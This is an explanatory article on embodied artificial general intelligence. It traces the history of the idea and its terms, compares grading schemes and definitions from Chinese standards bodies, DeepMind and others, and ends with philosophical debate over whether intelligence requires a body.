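# Embodied artificial general intelligence: what it means and how a claim to it could be tested

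## What is embodied AGI, and where did the idea come from?

Embodied artificial general intelligence, or embodied AGI, is a hypothetical machine that would perceive and act in the world about as capably as a person, in about as wide a range of situations. Existing robots can do parts of this. An ordinary home is a good place to see what doing all of it would involve.

Suppose a robot starts work in a flat it has never seen. The woman who lives there asks it to find her father's reading glasses, clean the kitchen and let him sleep after lunch, then leaves for work. The glasses are under a newspaper. A broken cup and a puddle of milk are on the kitchen floor, and her four-year-old is walking towards them barefoot. Her father calls out from the next room that the robot should leave the kitchen alone and that he will see to it himself.

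To get through the morning, the robot needs physical competence, the ability to predict and use the behaviour of objects, materials and forces. For example, a newspaper can hide a pair of glasses, milk makes tiles slippery, and a grip that suits a frying pan will snap a spectacle frame. The robot also needs social competence, the ability to infer what people want, believe and expect, and to act suitably among them. The grandfather may mean what he says or may only be polite, and he may not know about the cup. Finally, the robot needs practical competence, the ability to finish everyday tasks of many steps in unfamiliar places, and to notice and repair mistakes along the way. It has to find the dustpan without knowing which cupboard it is in, and if the rubbish bag splits on the way out, it has to notice, sweep up again and still remember the glasses. Real situations usually require several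 of these abilities at once. To keep the child away from the shards, for example, the robot has to use all three within a couple of seconds.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with abilities about as broad as a person's. Definitions differ on which abilities count and how well the machine must perform, and some leave out bodily skills altogether. Generality is the range of tasks an agent can do, as distinct from how well it does any one of them. A robot vacuum cleaner may sweep better than its owner but has almost no generality. Some factory robots fall in between. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes robots that move along an assembly line and build a sports car, then an SUV, then a light truck. They are more general than most factory robots, which stand in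 one place and repeat one job, but their range of tasks is still much narrower than a person's.

Embodied AI is AI that perceives and acts through a body, either a robot or a simulated body in a virtual world. People draw the boundary in different places. In *Embodied AI Agents*, Fung, Bachrach and colleagues at Meta (2025) count on-screen avatars and smart glasses as embodied, the glasses because they perceive the wearer's surroundings and help the wearer act. They exclude agents that exist only on the web without a visual form, and robots that follow remote commands or a fixed program, because such robots lack autonomy. Chinese usage is broader. Hannas and colleagues list drones, self-driving cars, household appliances and even a "large social simulator" that the Chinese government has rolled out in Wuhan. Because the term covers such different systems, anyone making a claim about embodied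 AI has to specify which body they mean.

A situated agent must act from its own position, with partial information and limited time, in surroundings that change. A household robot, for example, cannot see through a cupboard door, and a child near it keeps walking while it computes. Being situated is different from having a body. A welding arm in a cage faces almost none of these constraints, while a program bidding in a live auction faces many of them without a body. Embodied AGI would have a body, be situated, and handle open-ended real-world tasks and interactions with people at about human level.

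### How a robot system works today

A present-day robot works in a loop in which sensors take readings, software turns the readings and the owner's instruction into movement commands, motors carry out the commands, and the sensors pick up whatever has changed. For sensors, Fung and colleagues list colour cameras, touch sensors, force and torque sensors, audio sensors and inertial measurement units, which register acceleration and rotation. Developers arrange the software in two main ways. In one, a language model receives the instruction and a picture or description of the room and writes out steps ("lift the newspaper", "pick up the glasses"), and separate control software works out the joint movements for each step. In the other, a single neural network called a vision-language-action model takes in images and instructions and outputs robot movements directly.

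A person can read a written plan, but the plan may include a step that the robot's hand cannot carry out. The single network avoids the handover from planner to hand, but it needs more computing. Hannas and colleagues report that a robotics centre in Chengdu runs its humanoid on a series of small models for perception and execution that run on the robot itself, whereas single end-to-end models require heavy cloud computing. Relying on a distant data centre can add a delay, which matters if the child crosses the kitchen while the robot is waiting.

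Fung and colleagues criticise the common practice of training networks to predict the next word or pixel. They argue that these networks use their capacity on surface detail and miss what planning needs. They propose a world model that predicts how the surroundings will change and how an action would affect them, together with a "mental world model" of what the user intends. The company behind this research programme has products to sell in the area, but the robot in the flat also needs to understand both things and people.

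Much of the training and testing of embodied AI happens in simulation. Learning by trial and error takes an enormous number of trials, and a real robot has to make them one at a time, wearing out its parts and breaking objects. A simulator can run thousands at once, reset the scene instantly and give every competing system exactly the same task. One platform in Shanghai, according to Hannas and colleagues, can train 100 different kinds of robot with a single codebase. But simulated milk and cloth behave only as realistically as they have been modelled, so skills learned in simulation may not carry over to the real world. Researchers call this step "sim-to-real" transfer, and a Chinese survey of the field by Liu Yang and co-workers lists it as one of the four main targets of embodied AI. Hannas and colleagues concede that it is hard to establish how well Chinese laboratories have managed it.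 A system that scores well in a simulated kitchen still has to be shown to work in a real one.

### Turing's two routes

The idea of embodied AGI is decades older than the name. In 1948 the British mathematician Alan Turing wrote *Intelligent Machinery*, a paper on whether and how people might build a thinking machine. The roboticist Brooks points out in *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence* that the paper distinguishes embodied from disembodied intelligence. Turing imagined taking a man and replacing every part of him with machinery such as television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels and "handling servo-mechanisms", with a computer "of immense size" controlling it from a distance. He thought this was probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine, but he rejected it as too slow and impractical. He proposed instead to see what a brain more or less without a body could do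 at games, language learning, translation, cryptography and mathematics.

Brooks writes in one place that this list set much of the early direction of AI research, and in another that it "either set or predicted" that direction. The second claim seems safer because, by his own account, the paper did not appear in print until 1970 and many early researchers did not know of it.

Turing (1950) introduced the imitation game, in which a judge questions a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Near the end of the paper, he asked where work on such a machine should begin. He wrote that many people would start with something very abstract, like chess. Another option was to give the machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teach it to understand and speak English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. He did not know which approach was right and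 thought people should try both.

Turing's second proposal is hard to read as an early manifesto for robots, because in the same pages he played down the machine's need for a body. He suggested programming a child's mind, which he hoped would be much simpler than an adult's, and then educating it. The experimenter would try one child machine, see how well it learned, alter it and try again, much as evolution does but faster. The machine would have no legs, so nobody could ask it to fill the coal scuttle, and it might have no eyes. Turing did not think this would prevent its education, because Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, had shown that education can succeed as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means. He worried more about how much information could reach the pupil. Rewards and punishments alone carry too little, so the machine would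 also need some "unemotional" channel, such as a symbolic language in which the teacher could give orders.

So Turing saw the senses as one promising way to teach a machine, and a complete body as optional. He guessed that the brain uses most of its storage for visual impressions, and that a billion bits would be enough to play the imitation game, "at any rate against a blind man".

Brooks took up the embodied route himself. *Humanoid Robots*, by Adams, Breazeal and colleagues, recounts that his group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began a humanoid robot project in 1993 to explore theories of human intelligence. In 1994 MIT News described the robot, Cog, as having a torso with two arms, two hands, three degrees of freedom (independent directions of movement) in the neck and in the hips, and a computer brain modelled on human neuroanatomy. Cog could not have done a chore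 like filling a coal scuttle, but the project aimed for "something approaching general purpose cognitive abilities" in a robot that could operate in the same world as its makers.

The group had two reasons for the human shape, according to another MIT News article. The first was a theory that the form of the body shapes what a mind can think, so a machine would need a humanlike body to have humanlike thoughts. The second was that people find it easier to interact with a robot that looks like them, and the group expected Cog to learn from those interactions. "A child doesn't learn by sitting in a black box," said Brian Scassellati, then a graduate student on the project. Adams and colleagues wanted their robots to work autonomously and safely among people in natural workspaces and to use ordinary human social cues, which is close to what the woman in the flat would want.

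Brooks was already well known for arguing that robots could manage without detailed internal models of the world. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky objected to Cog, arguing that robotics was really a software problem and that the group should have built a simulation instead. By 2003 work on Cog had stopped, and the robot went to the MIT Museum without having come near general intelligence. This is little evidence for or against the idea that intelligence needs a body, because both believers in embodiment and sceptics could have expected Cog to fall short with the cameras, motors and computers of the 1990s.

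### Who coined the terms

The earliest documented use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, was writing about how molecular manufacturing and advanced AI might affect the military balance between states. The paper defines advanced artificial general intelligence as AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can do almost any job in industry or the armed forces that would otherwise need a human mind.

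Gubrud's examples include organising a mine or a factory, piloting an airplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. Several of these involve physical work, but he required the machine to replace only the human brain and assumed that the other equipment, such as the aircraft, already existed. He also did not require consciousness or any other competence "not strictly relevant" to the machine's application.

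The term spread from a different source. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title, "Real AI", was bound to annoy people. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he emailed friends for something better, and that Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but the existing alternative, "strong AI", implied that everyone else's systems were weak. It also had another meaning in philosophy, where John Searle had used it for the thesis that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. So the new phrase became the book's title, and Goertzel began to use it widely. He was told about Gubrud only some years later.

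Goertzel has reservations about every word in the term "artificial general intelligence". He writes that no real system will ever be totally general, because each will be better at some kinds of problem than at others. But he thinks some systems are more general than others, and he has proposed a formal definition that separates generality from degree of intelligence.

Some press accounts date the term much earlier. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025) places its origin in the mid-20th century, without giving a source, and says it first meant a computer able to do any task a human could, including making coffee or fixing a car. The article seems to have confused the term's origin with that of "artificial intelligence". The Oxford English Dictionary's first example of that phrase, according to Language Log's *The history of "artificial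 intelligence"*, is the proposal that John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues wrote in the summer of 1955 for a research project at Dartmouth College. The earliest known use of the longer term is still from 1997. The claim that it originally covered physical work has better support, since Gubrud's mines and airplanes show that such work was part of the idea from the term's first known appearance.

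The phrase "embodied AGI" has no similarly clear origin. Andrew Chi-Chih Yao, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, used it prominently in July 2023 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where he said, "Embodied AGI is the next step of large language model." CGTN's *Exclusive interview with Turing Award laureate Chi-Chih Yao* (2023) opens with this quotation. Jiemian News' *LLMs bring new hope and question to humanoid robots* reports that he also told the conference that the "speed of reinforcement" was still insufficient for embodied abilities, which involve both thinking and action.

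Five weeks before Yao spoke, the Beijing city government had named embodied intelligence among the new paths to general AI that it meant to explore. Hannas and colleagues trace how the idea then spread to higher levels of government. A grading guide from China's National Library of Standards, issued in October 2024, ranks AGI as the fifth and last stage of embodied intelligence. Beijing's plan for 2025 to 2027 calls for some 10,000 embodied robots and an industrial cluster worth 100 billion yuan, about $13.8 billion. In October 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee put embodied intelligence among the technologies for accelerated development. Hannas and colleagues find that many AI scientists and the major companies in the United States and Europe instead regard language models and their multimodal successors as the most promising path.

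All this money is weak evidence that embodiment leads to AGI, because the plans would produce useful robots even if it doesn't. Hannas and colleagues, who take the Chinese programme seriously, grant that embodiment "per se will not lead automatically to AGI" and that the research may simply yield more functional machines.

People use the phrase "embodied AGI" in different ways. Some see the body as a means of reaching AGI, while others make having a body part of the goal. In *Position: A Call for Embodied AI*, Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl present embodied AI as the next fundamental step in the pursuit of AGI, with perception, action, memory and learning as its essential components. Wang Yequan and Sun Aixin, quoted by Hannas and colleagues, allow both readings, describing embodied AI as either an essential pathway to AGI or part of what the term means. A third use concerns how to demonstrate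 AGI. Tan and Jaiswal argue in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* that AGI requires embodiment and that embodiment is also the key to demonstrating it. In *The Tong Test*, Peng, Han and colleagues (2024) propose evaluating AGI through physical and social interactions in changing environments.

One of these claims could be false and another true. A machine might learn everything it knows from text and video and still do well in the grandfather's kitchen. That would refute the claim about the route, but the kitchen would remain as good a test as before. Another machine might learn through a robot body and then be used only to answer letters.

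## How do definitions of AGI treat the body?

A machine that only answers written messages could qualify as AGI under some definitions. Others require physical work as well, and a third group counts physical skill in a machine's favour without requiring it. The choice of definition has become important because language models have advanced much further than robots. A company whose chatbot outperforms most lawyers and accountants could reasonably claim AGI if the definition covers only mental work, but it would still have to develop a capable robot if the definition includes tasks such as cleaning a kitchen.

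The earliest known definition is a mixture, since Gubrud's AGI could do physical jobs but had to replace only the human mind.

### Wang and Sun's definition

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Toward Embodied AGI*, define embodied AGI as embodied AI that interacts with people in a humanlike way and performs "diverse, open-ended real-world tasks" as proficiently as a person. They treat it as the overlap between AGI and embodied AI, so their definition allows for AGI without a body.

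*How Far Are We From AGI* (Feng, Jin and colleagues, 2024), which is cited in support of the stronger view that a body belongs in the definition of AGI itself, ranks AGI in three levels. At the first level, AI matches or beats people on particular benchmarks. At the second, it can fully replace them in real-world tasks. If those tasks include plumbing, a machine without a body stays at the first level however high its benchmark scores are.

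Wang and Sun assess a robot along four dimensions. The first is the range of its senses. The robot in the flat would need to hear the irritation in the grandfather's voice and feel the heat of a pan, but most vision-language-action models take in only images and text. The second is real-time response. Most of the systems they reviewed took in a complete instruction before acting on it, so they performed badly when the instruction or the room changed halfway through. The third is generalisation to new surroundings and new kinds of task, and Wang and Sun find much more progress on surroundings. The fourth is humanlike cognition, in which they include self-awareness, an understanding of social ties, a growing memory for skills, and the ability to revise old knowledge in light of new experience.

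They then set out five levels, modelled on the levels of automated driving.

| Level | Senses | Humanlike cognition | Real-time response | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Partial | No | No | New surroundings |
| L2 | Partial | No | No | Similar tasks |
| L3 | Full | No | Partial | A limited set of task types |
| L4 | Full | Partial | Yes | Open-ended tasks |
| L5 | Full | Yes | Yes | Open-ended tasks |

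An L1 robot does one job. GraspVLA, for example, is a model that only picks things up, though it can handle changes in lighting, background and object height. An L2 robot can break an instruction into steps from a fixed set of skills, such as grasping something and then cutting it. An L3 robot can do jobs as different as grasping and dancing and adjusts when someone changes the instruction, but it is still unreliable on anything completely new.

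At L4, a robot can handle a broad range of unfamiliar tasks. In the flat, it might tape up the split rubbish bag without having been trained to tape bags, because it can predict what the tape will do. At L5, it meets a wide range of people's daily needs and also understands feelings and relationships, so it could tell whether the grandfather really wanted to clean the kitchen himself.

Wang and Sun placed the robots of 2025 between L1 and L2. They judged that Helix, a system from the American company Figure, approached L2 because it could split a complex instruction into smaller tasks and carry them out alone or with a second robot. Another model, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, was trained on a mixture of tasks but was still mostly applied in new places rather than to new kinds of work. Wang and Sun based these judgments on their reading of the literature and did not test the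 robots on a common set of tasks.

The dimensions can also conflict. A larger network may reason better, but it takes longer to compute, and Wang and Sun note that models such as π0.5 stay under 5 billion parameters so that they can control a robot in real time. Some developers get round this by dividing the work between networks. *Research Progress on Embodied Intelligent Robots*, a mid-2026 review by Xu, Guo and colleagues, describes Figure's later Helix 02, in which a slow network plans, a faster one sets targets for the joints 200 times a second, and a third controls balance and contact 1,000 times a second. Speed of this kind meets only part of the requirement, because a robot that corrects its balance quickly could still fail to notice that its owner had changed her mind.

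### Two problems with the levels

Wang and Sun give no pass mark for their levels. An L1 robot must work "reliably" and an L4 robot must handle a "broad range" of unseen tasks, but they do not say how many failures are too many, how broad the range is, or whose performance counts as human level. If a robot cleans 80 kitchens out of 100, one laboratory could call it L4 and another L3 without either contradicting the definitions.

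In Wang and Sun's analogy with driving, a person monitors the car at L3, steps in occasionally at L4 and never steps in at L5. A tester could similarly count how often a household robot needs help. Wang and Sun set no number for this, and zero would be an odd target, since even a good cleaner asks where the glasses go in someone else's home.

They also have no rule for grading a robot that is more advanced in one dimension than another. A robot might be able to cook in any kitchen without understanding that the two people eating are married. It would belong at L4 for generalisation but no higher than L3 for humanlike cognition. *From Screens to Scenes* (2025), a survey of embodied AI in healthcare, proposes its own five levels across four dimensions and notes that a system may not fit neatly into one level.

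The requirement for humanlike cognition is the more serious problem. In the table, L4 and L5 differ only in their requirements for humanlike cognition and in an extra safety mechanism in the body. A robot that already does open-ended tasks in real time would therefore become embodied AGI by becoming more like a person. Wang and Sun are also inconsistent about when humanlike cognition starts to matter, since their table doesn't require it before L4 but their text calls it essential at every level.

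*Toward Embodied AGI* gives two reasons for including humanlike cognition. Copying the way the brain learns could make robots more capable, and robots that understood themselves and their social ties would be better to interact with. Both may be true, but neither is evidence that useful work depends on humanlike cognition. The paper's conclusion treats humanlike behaviour as a premise of the whole discussion.

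The case for humanlike cognition is stronger for some parts than for others. A household robot benefits if it can learn a new skill without losing an old one, and if it remembers that the dustpan has moved. Wang and Sun want the network to keep such things in its own parameters instead of an external store, but the woman in the flat would hardly care where the robot stored the dustpan's new location. Knowing that the old man is her father would also help the robot with real work. The case for self-awareness is the weakest. A robot has to keep track of its arms and of what it has agreed to do, but Wang and Sun don't show why it would also need a lasting sense of identity.

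### China's grading guides

The Chinese grading guide of October 2024, *Embodied Intelligence: A Guide to Grading the Stages of Intelligent Development*, puts AGI at the top of a similar ladder. Hannas and colleagues attribute the guide to the National Library of Standards, citing the library's website. Xu and colleagues attribute it to the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association, which fits the guide's number, T/SAIAS 016-2024. The guide is therefore a group standard, which Chinese associations write and companies adopt voluntarily, and it has less authority than the library's name suggests.

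The robot industry was heavily involved in the guide. Li reports in *Shanghai takes national lead in humanoid robots* that the city's humanoid robot innovation centre unveiled it together with leading companies. Some of the organisations that launched the scale would therefore have their own products graded on it. The Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality listed the scale among the city's results for 2024.

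The guide has five grades, but Xu and colleagues summarise its criteria in only three bands:

- **G1:** The system has basic intelligence. It relies on preset rules or simple perception and carries out basic operations in restricted settings.
- **G2 and G3:** The system combines several senses, adapts to changing conditions and keeps improving by learning from data.
- **G4 and G5:** The system has general intelligence, makes its own decisions and carries out complex tasks.

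These descriptions do not settle where AGI begins. Hannas and colleagues identify it with G5 alone, while Xu and colleagues describe G4 and G5 together as the arrival of general intelligence. In an interview in Tongji University's *How Pudong Can Further Strengthen the Standardized Layout of Humanoid Robots* (2025), Xing Boyang, who directs research and development at the Shanghai centre, explained that the grades define a system's level of intelligence, the capability of its model and the type of data the model mainly uses. He said that setting the exact boundaries between the five grades had been one of the more complicated parts, and that robots have to progress from fixed workstations to open and changing surroundings. This describes how robots should progress, but a tester would still need a list of tasks, a success rate and a human comparison group whose results on the same tasks set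 the standard.

A second Chinese standard is more specific. China Daily's *First humanoid robot intelligence grading standard released* (2025) describes a scheme from the Chinese Institute of Electronics, led by the Beijing humanoid robot centre, that rates robots from L1 to L5 on four dimensions. Xu and colleagues list a core ability for each level. In physical execution, for example, a robot progresses from basic movement at L1 through coordinating several tasks, using tools and performing complex operations to moving as flexibly as a person at L5. In cooperation, it recognises emotions at L3 and works in a group at L5. Separate ratings make it easier to describe a robot that is better on some dimensions than others, although "complex operations" still has no numerical threshold.

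New grading scales keep appearing. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) has six levels, from L0 to L5, and describes the top one as unbounded, general-purpose physical agency in any surroundings. The label "L4" may therefore mean quite different things depending on which scale a robot's maker has used. Xu and colleagues conclude that researchers and standards bodies have not agreed on which abilities to grade or how to decide that a robot has reached a given level. They also report that a national grading standard was still in preparation.

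Chinese officials have meanwhile moved on to testing methods. CGTN (2026) reported in March that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and more than 40 other institutions had drafted the country's first industry standard for embodied AI. According to Science and Technology Daily's *Landmark Yardstick for Embodied AI Released* (2026), the standard covers benchmark testing methods and was due to take effect on 1 June. The Beijing Municipal Administration for Market Regulation's *Specification of Visual Cognitive Ability Test of Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), in force since 1 September, goes further by treating AGI in the home as something to test now, although most people reserve the term for a future machine.

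### Whether a simulated body counts

Chinese writers often count a simulated body as a body. Hannas and colleagues observe that "embodiment" in Chinese usage covers both physical and virtual implementations, and cite a 2024 plan from Beijing's Haidian district that defines it as real-time interaction with either kind of environment. By this definition, an agent that cleans a virtual kitchen is embodied, but it would not meet Wang and Sun's definition, which specifies real-world tasks.

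The broad usage is also found outside China. Fung and colleagues at Meta count on-screen avatars as embodied, and Xu and colleagues quote the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li as saying that "embodied" refers to interacting with an environment and acting in it, not simply to having a physical form. Several newer definitions are narrower. In a text agreed in 2025 and quoted by Xu and colleagues, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency that sets technical standards, defines embodied AI as AI integrated with a physical entity, able to interact with the physical world on its own and adapt to it. The ITU's *Embodied AI* page likewise refers to connecting AI models to physical devices such as robots. After comparing these definitions, Xu and colleagues also list dependence on a physical body as one of the field's three core features.

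Whether simulated bodies count affects what a claim of G5 would mean, because a developer who counts them could claim general embodied intelligence without ever having tested the system on real objects.

### Definitions without physical tasks

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, makes the best-known argument for leaving physical tasks out of the definition. It compares earlier definitions and sets out principles for a better one. It rates systems on how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and a "Virtuoso" the 99th. To count as AGI at any of these levels, a system must perform that well across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new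 skills.

"Levels of AGI" restricts its definition to non-physical tasks, partly because most existing definitions already focused on mental tasks and partly because the physical abilities of AI systems lagged behind the rest. The paper also treats it as uncertain whether a machine needs a body to acquire the knowledge of the world that some mental tasks require. If it does, embodiment may be critical to some routes to AGI, but the body would then be part of the method and not part of the standard. The paper concludes that physical skill makes a system more general but is not a prerequisite for AGI, while the ability to learn new tasks and to know when to ask a person for help are prerequisites.

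Morris and colleagues treat the body as optional. Their argument about routes to AGI is sound, because a standard for what a machine can do need not specify how it learned to do it. Their argument from the slow progress of robots is weaker. If machines lag at physical tasks, we have reason to expect mental AGI first, but not to exclude physical tasks from general intelligence. The lag could equally be a sign that the machines are not yet general.

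Wang and Sun cite this paper as an inspiration for their own levels, though they require a body and it makes one optional. The two schemes also differ on humanlike thinking. Another of Morris and colleagues' principles is to judge a system only by what it can do, so a machine need not think or understand as people do. Their percentiles define "human level" more clearly than Wang and Sun's scheme does, but neither scheme specifies which tasks to include or what share of them a system must master.

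Later work still emphasizes the mind. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on the DeepMind levels with a taxonomy of the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should be able to match. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which scores AI systems on separate cognitive abilities, omits motor skills and touch on the grounds that the test should measure the mind "rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors". Actuators are the motors and other parts that produce movement.

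This is a fair reason not to mark a machine down for a weak motor. But much of physical skill is control, and gripping a spectacle frame with the right force takes judgement as well as fingers. Testers can separate the two by having a person operate the robot by remote control. If the person can clean the kitchen and the robot's own software cannot do it with the same arms and cameras, the hardware is good enough for the task.

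OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Read literally, this includes physical jobs such as building, nursing, cooking and driving. Whether a system could meet the definition without doing them depends on how "most" is measured, and the charter does not specify whether to count jobs, hours or wages. Counting wages would probably favour office work, while counting hours would give more weight to manual work. Housework is also hard to classify, because cleaning a kitchen has a market price when a paid cleaner does it but not when someone who lives there does.

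Morris and colleagues noticed other problems with the charter's wording. Some abilities that people associate with intelligence, such as emotional understanding, have no clear economic value. Legal or social barriers might also keep a system from doing valuable work it is capable of. *A Definition of AGI* distinguishes human-level AI from what it calls economy-level AI, and counts only the first as AGI. A machine could therefore satisfy either that definition or OpenAI's without satisfying the other.

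### Who gains from which definition

The lag in robotics that Morris and colleagues mentioned in 2023 persists. *Embodied AI* (Chang, Arcesati and Junusova, 2026), a study from the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, found in April that China's humanoid robots still worked mostly in small trials at single sites. The founder of UBTech, a leading Chinese manufacturer, said they were "only half as efficient as humans" in factories. Many of the videos of robots dancing and kickboxing show machines that are preprogrammed or remotely controlled.

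Language models had much more to show than robots, and a definition confined to mental tasks suits the large American and European companies that build them. It covers what they already sell, and they can test progress on it without building robots. OpenAI had a more direct stake in the definition. Under the structure it published in 2023, its board had the power to decide when the company had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licences excluded AGI. People could read its charter's definition of AGI as including or excluding physical work, which gave the board more discretion.

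Self-interest does not fully explain how companies define AGI, though. Google DeepMind has one of the strongest robotics programmes in the world. Chang and colleagues credit it with originating the vision-language-action model and still rank it among the leaders. If the company had simply written its strengths into its definition, we would expect *Levels of AGI* to require physical tasks, but it does not.

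China, by contrast, has an incentive to favor a route to AGI that goes through robots, because it would start from a better position than on a route that depends on computing power alone. Chang and colleagues report that China made about 12,800 humanoids in 2025, roughly 90 percent of the world's total, and that it has 63 percent of the key companies in the supply chain for their parts. Its electric car makers can reuse their batteries, cameras and other sensors in robots. China is weaker in software, and its robotics companies still depend on chips and programs from the American company Nvidia.

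The government has backed that route heavily. Embodied intelligence entered the premier's annual work report in March 2025, and Xu and colleagues list it among the six future industries of the five-year plan that began in 2026. In April 2026 the education ministry made it an undergraduate degree subject, with nine universities approved to start. Chang and colleagues report that a national venture fund and three regional ones have 1 trillion yuan (about 120 billion euros) to invest over 20 years in robotics and other new technologies, and some local governments pay up to 30 percent of the cost of automation projects.

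City plans mention AGI alongside industrial targets. The Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission's action plan for 2025 to 2027 opens with a description of embodied intelligence as an important technical path to AGI, then sets targets of at least 50 core companies, 50 mass-produced products and 100 large-scale applications. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai maps out plan for embodied AI* (2025) sets targets of 100 leading companies, 100 uses and 100 competitive products by 2027, with core output above 50 billion yuan.

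Officials and companies also gain from the grading guides. In the Tongji interview, the economist Ruan Qingsong argued that policymakers have no basis for policy without a standard, and that standards help China "seize the right to speak" in international negotiations over them. A scale with AGI at the top also appeals to robot makers because a machine that only sorts parts already qualifies for the first level.

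The idea did not originate with the policy. Tan and Jaiswal argued in 2023 that AGI requires embodiment, and Brooks's group was building Cog thirty years earlier. The government also has many reasons unrelated to AGI for wanting robots. Chang and colleagues name labour shortages, rising wages, surveillance and military modernisation, and they include AGI among the expected benefits only with the word "possibly".

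Not all Chinese researchers make the body central either. Hannas and colleagues report that Huang Tiejun, founder of the academy where Wang works, names three paths to AGI: models built on large amounts of data and computing, embodied models, and emulation of the brain. In *Human Intelligence-Inspired Testing for the Developmental Stages of Artificial General Intelligence*, Peng, He and colleagues (2026) first compare an AI system's basic cognitive abilities with those of children at different ages, and test its performance in real environments only in a final stage.

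## Does general intelligence require a body?

The claim that general intelligence requires a body can mean three things. One is that a body is part of what intelligence is, so a machine without one could only imitate thinking. Another is that a machine needs a body to become intelligent, as a child does. A third is that a fair test of general ability must include physical tasks, such as cleaning a kitchen. Writers often conflate these claims. Experiments on how babies learn, for example, are good evidence about learning, but they don't settle what belongs in a test.

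### Is a body part of what intelligence is?

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began arguing that the body matters to intelligence when many AI researchers hoped to capture intelligence in formal rules for handling symbols. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, quoted by Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, hypothesized that a physical symbol system has the "necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". If they are right, any computer with the right program can be generally intelligent. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Hubert Dreyfus observed that these researchers had to leave the body out of their theory because their computers had none. He added that they were following a tradition from Plato to Descartes that saw the body only as an obstacle to reason.

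Dreyfus based his objection on how people acquire skills. A learner driver follows rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed. An experienced driver changes gear by the sound of the engine while talking about something else, and may be unable to state any rule. Drawing on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, Dreyfus concluded that people store skills as dispositions to respond to situations, "not as representations in the mind".

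Dreyfus also argued that rules work only against a background of understanding that nobody has written down. When the woman in the flat tells the robot to "clean the kitchen", she does not add that it should keep her daughter's drawing and throw away the envelope next to it. A programmer could add a rule about drawings, but would then need more rules about when to apply it, and those would need further rules, without end. People manage without such rules because they have experience of living with kitchens. In *The Current Relevance of Merleau-Ponty's Phenomenology of Embodiment*, Dreyfus separates three things that people bring to a situation: the structure of the human body, the skills that all normal people acquire, and the know-how of a particular culture. For example, only a person who has experience of mailboxes sees one as something to post letters in.

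This objection was powerful against hand-written programs but is weaker against neural networks, which nobody programs with rules about drawings and envelopes. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, grants that a language model without a body lacks bodily know-how. But he cites research in which brief extra training adapted such models to control a body, and suggests they had already learned much of the necessary background from text. Cultural know-how of the mailbox kind is also what people write about most. Dreyfus was right that explicit rules are not enough, but a machine doesn't need a body to work without them.

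Brooks, an engineer whose group built Cog, criticized the same view. In papers from around 1990, he argued that a robot does not need a detailed internal model of its surroundings because it can look at the surroundings themselves, which are always up to date. He built robots in layers, each of which linked sensors to motors. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a higher one sent it towards distant places. A household robot built this way would look again for the child instead of calculating where the child ought to be by now.

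Critics often thought Brooks rejected all internal representations. Jordanous quotes Brooks's complaint about this in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*. His objection was to the traditional requirement for "an objective model of the world with individuated entities", each tracked over time. Even so, a robot can't find a pair of glasses under a newspaper just by looking again. It needs some idea of where someone might have put them down.

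Brooks's argument also may not require a robot. In *Intelligence without Robots*, Etzioni replied that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research, and proposed using operating systems and databases instead, where experiments are cheaper and easier. Brooks made a good case for situated agents, but an agent can be situated without having a body. For example, a program that lists the files in a folder before deleting one is checking its environment instead of relying on a stored model.

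Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything to the computer itself. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary would look up one unfamiliar string of characters, find only more unfamiliar strings, and never arrive at a meaning. Code-breakers do something similar with ancient languages, but they already know another language and a good deal about the world. Someone learning Chinese this way as a first language would have neither advantage, and Harnad thought the task would be impossible even with access to all of Chinese literature.

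His solution was to connect some symbols to the senses. A creature first forms "iconic" representations, which are internal copies of the patterns that objects produce on its senses, and uses them to tell one horse from another. It then learns "categorical" representations, which keep only the features that distinguish horses from whatever it might confuse with them. The word "horse" attaches to these features. Once "horse" and "stripes" are both connected to the senses in this way, "zebra" can be defined as a horse with stripes, and somebody who has never seen a zebra could recognise one from that description. So only a basic set of words needs to be connected directly to the senses.

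Harnad's argument supports the claim about what intelligence is if understanding the meaning of words is part of intelligence. But the argument requires much less than a human body. Harnad set motor skills aside in the paper, though he assumed they mattered too, and a camera on a shelf could in principle learn to sort horses from mules. He also wrote that grounding is a problem only for people who want to model the mind. If an AI developer could get all the intelligent performance they wanted from ungrounded symbols, Harnad saw no reason to demand that the symbols mean anything to the machine, though he suspected that grounding would improve performance in robotics and machine vision.

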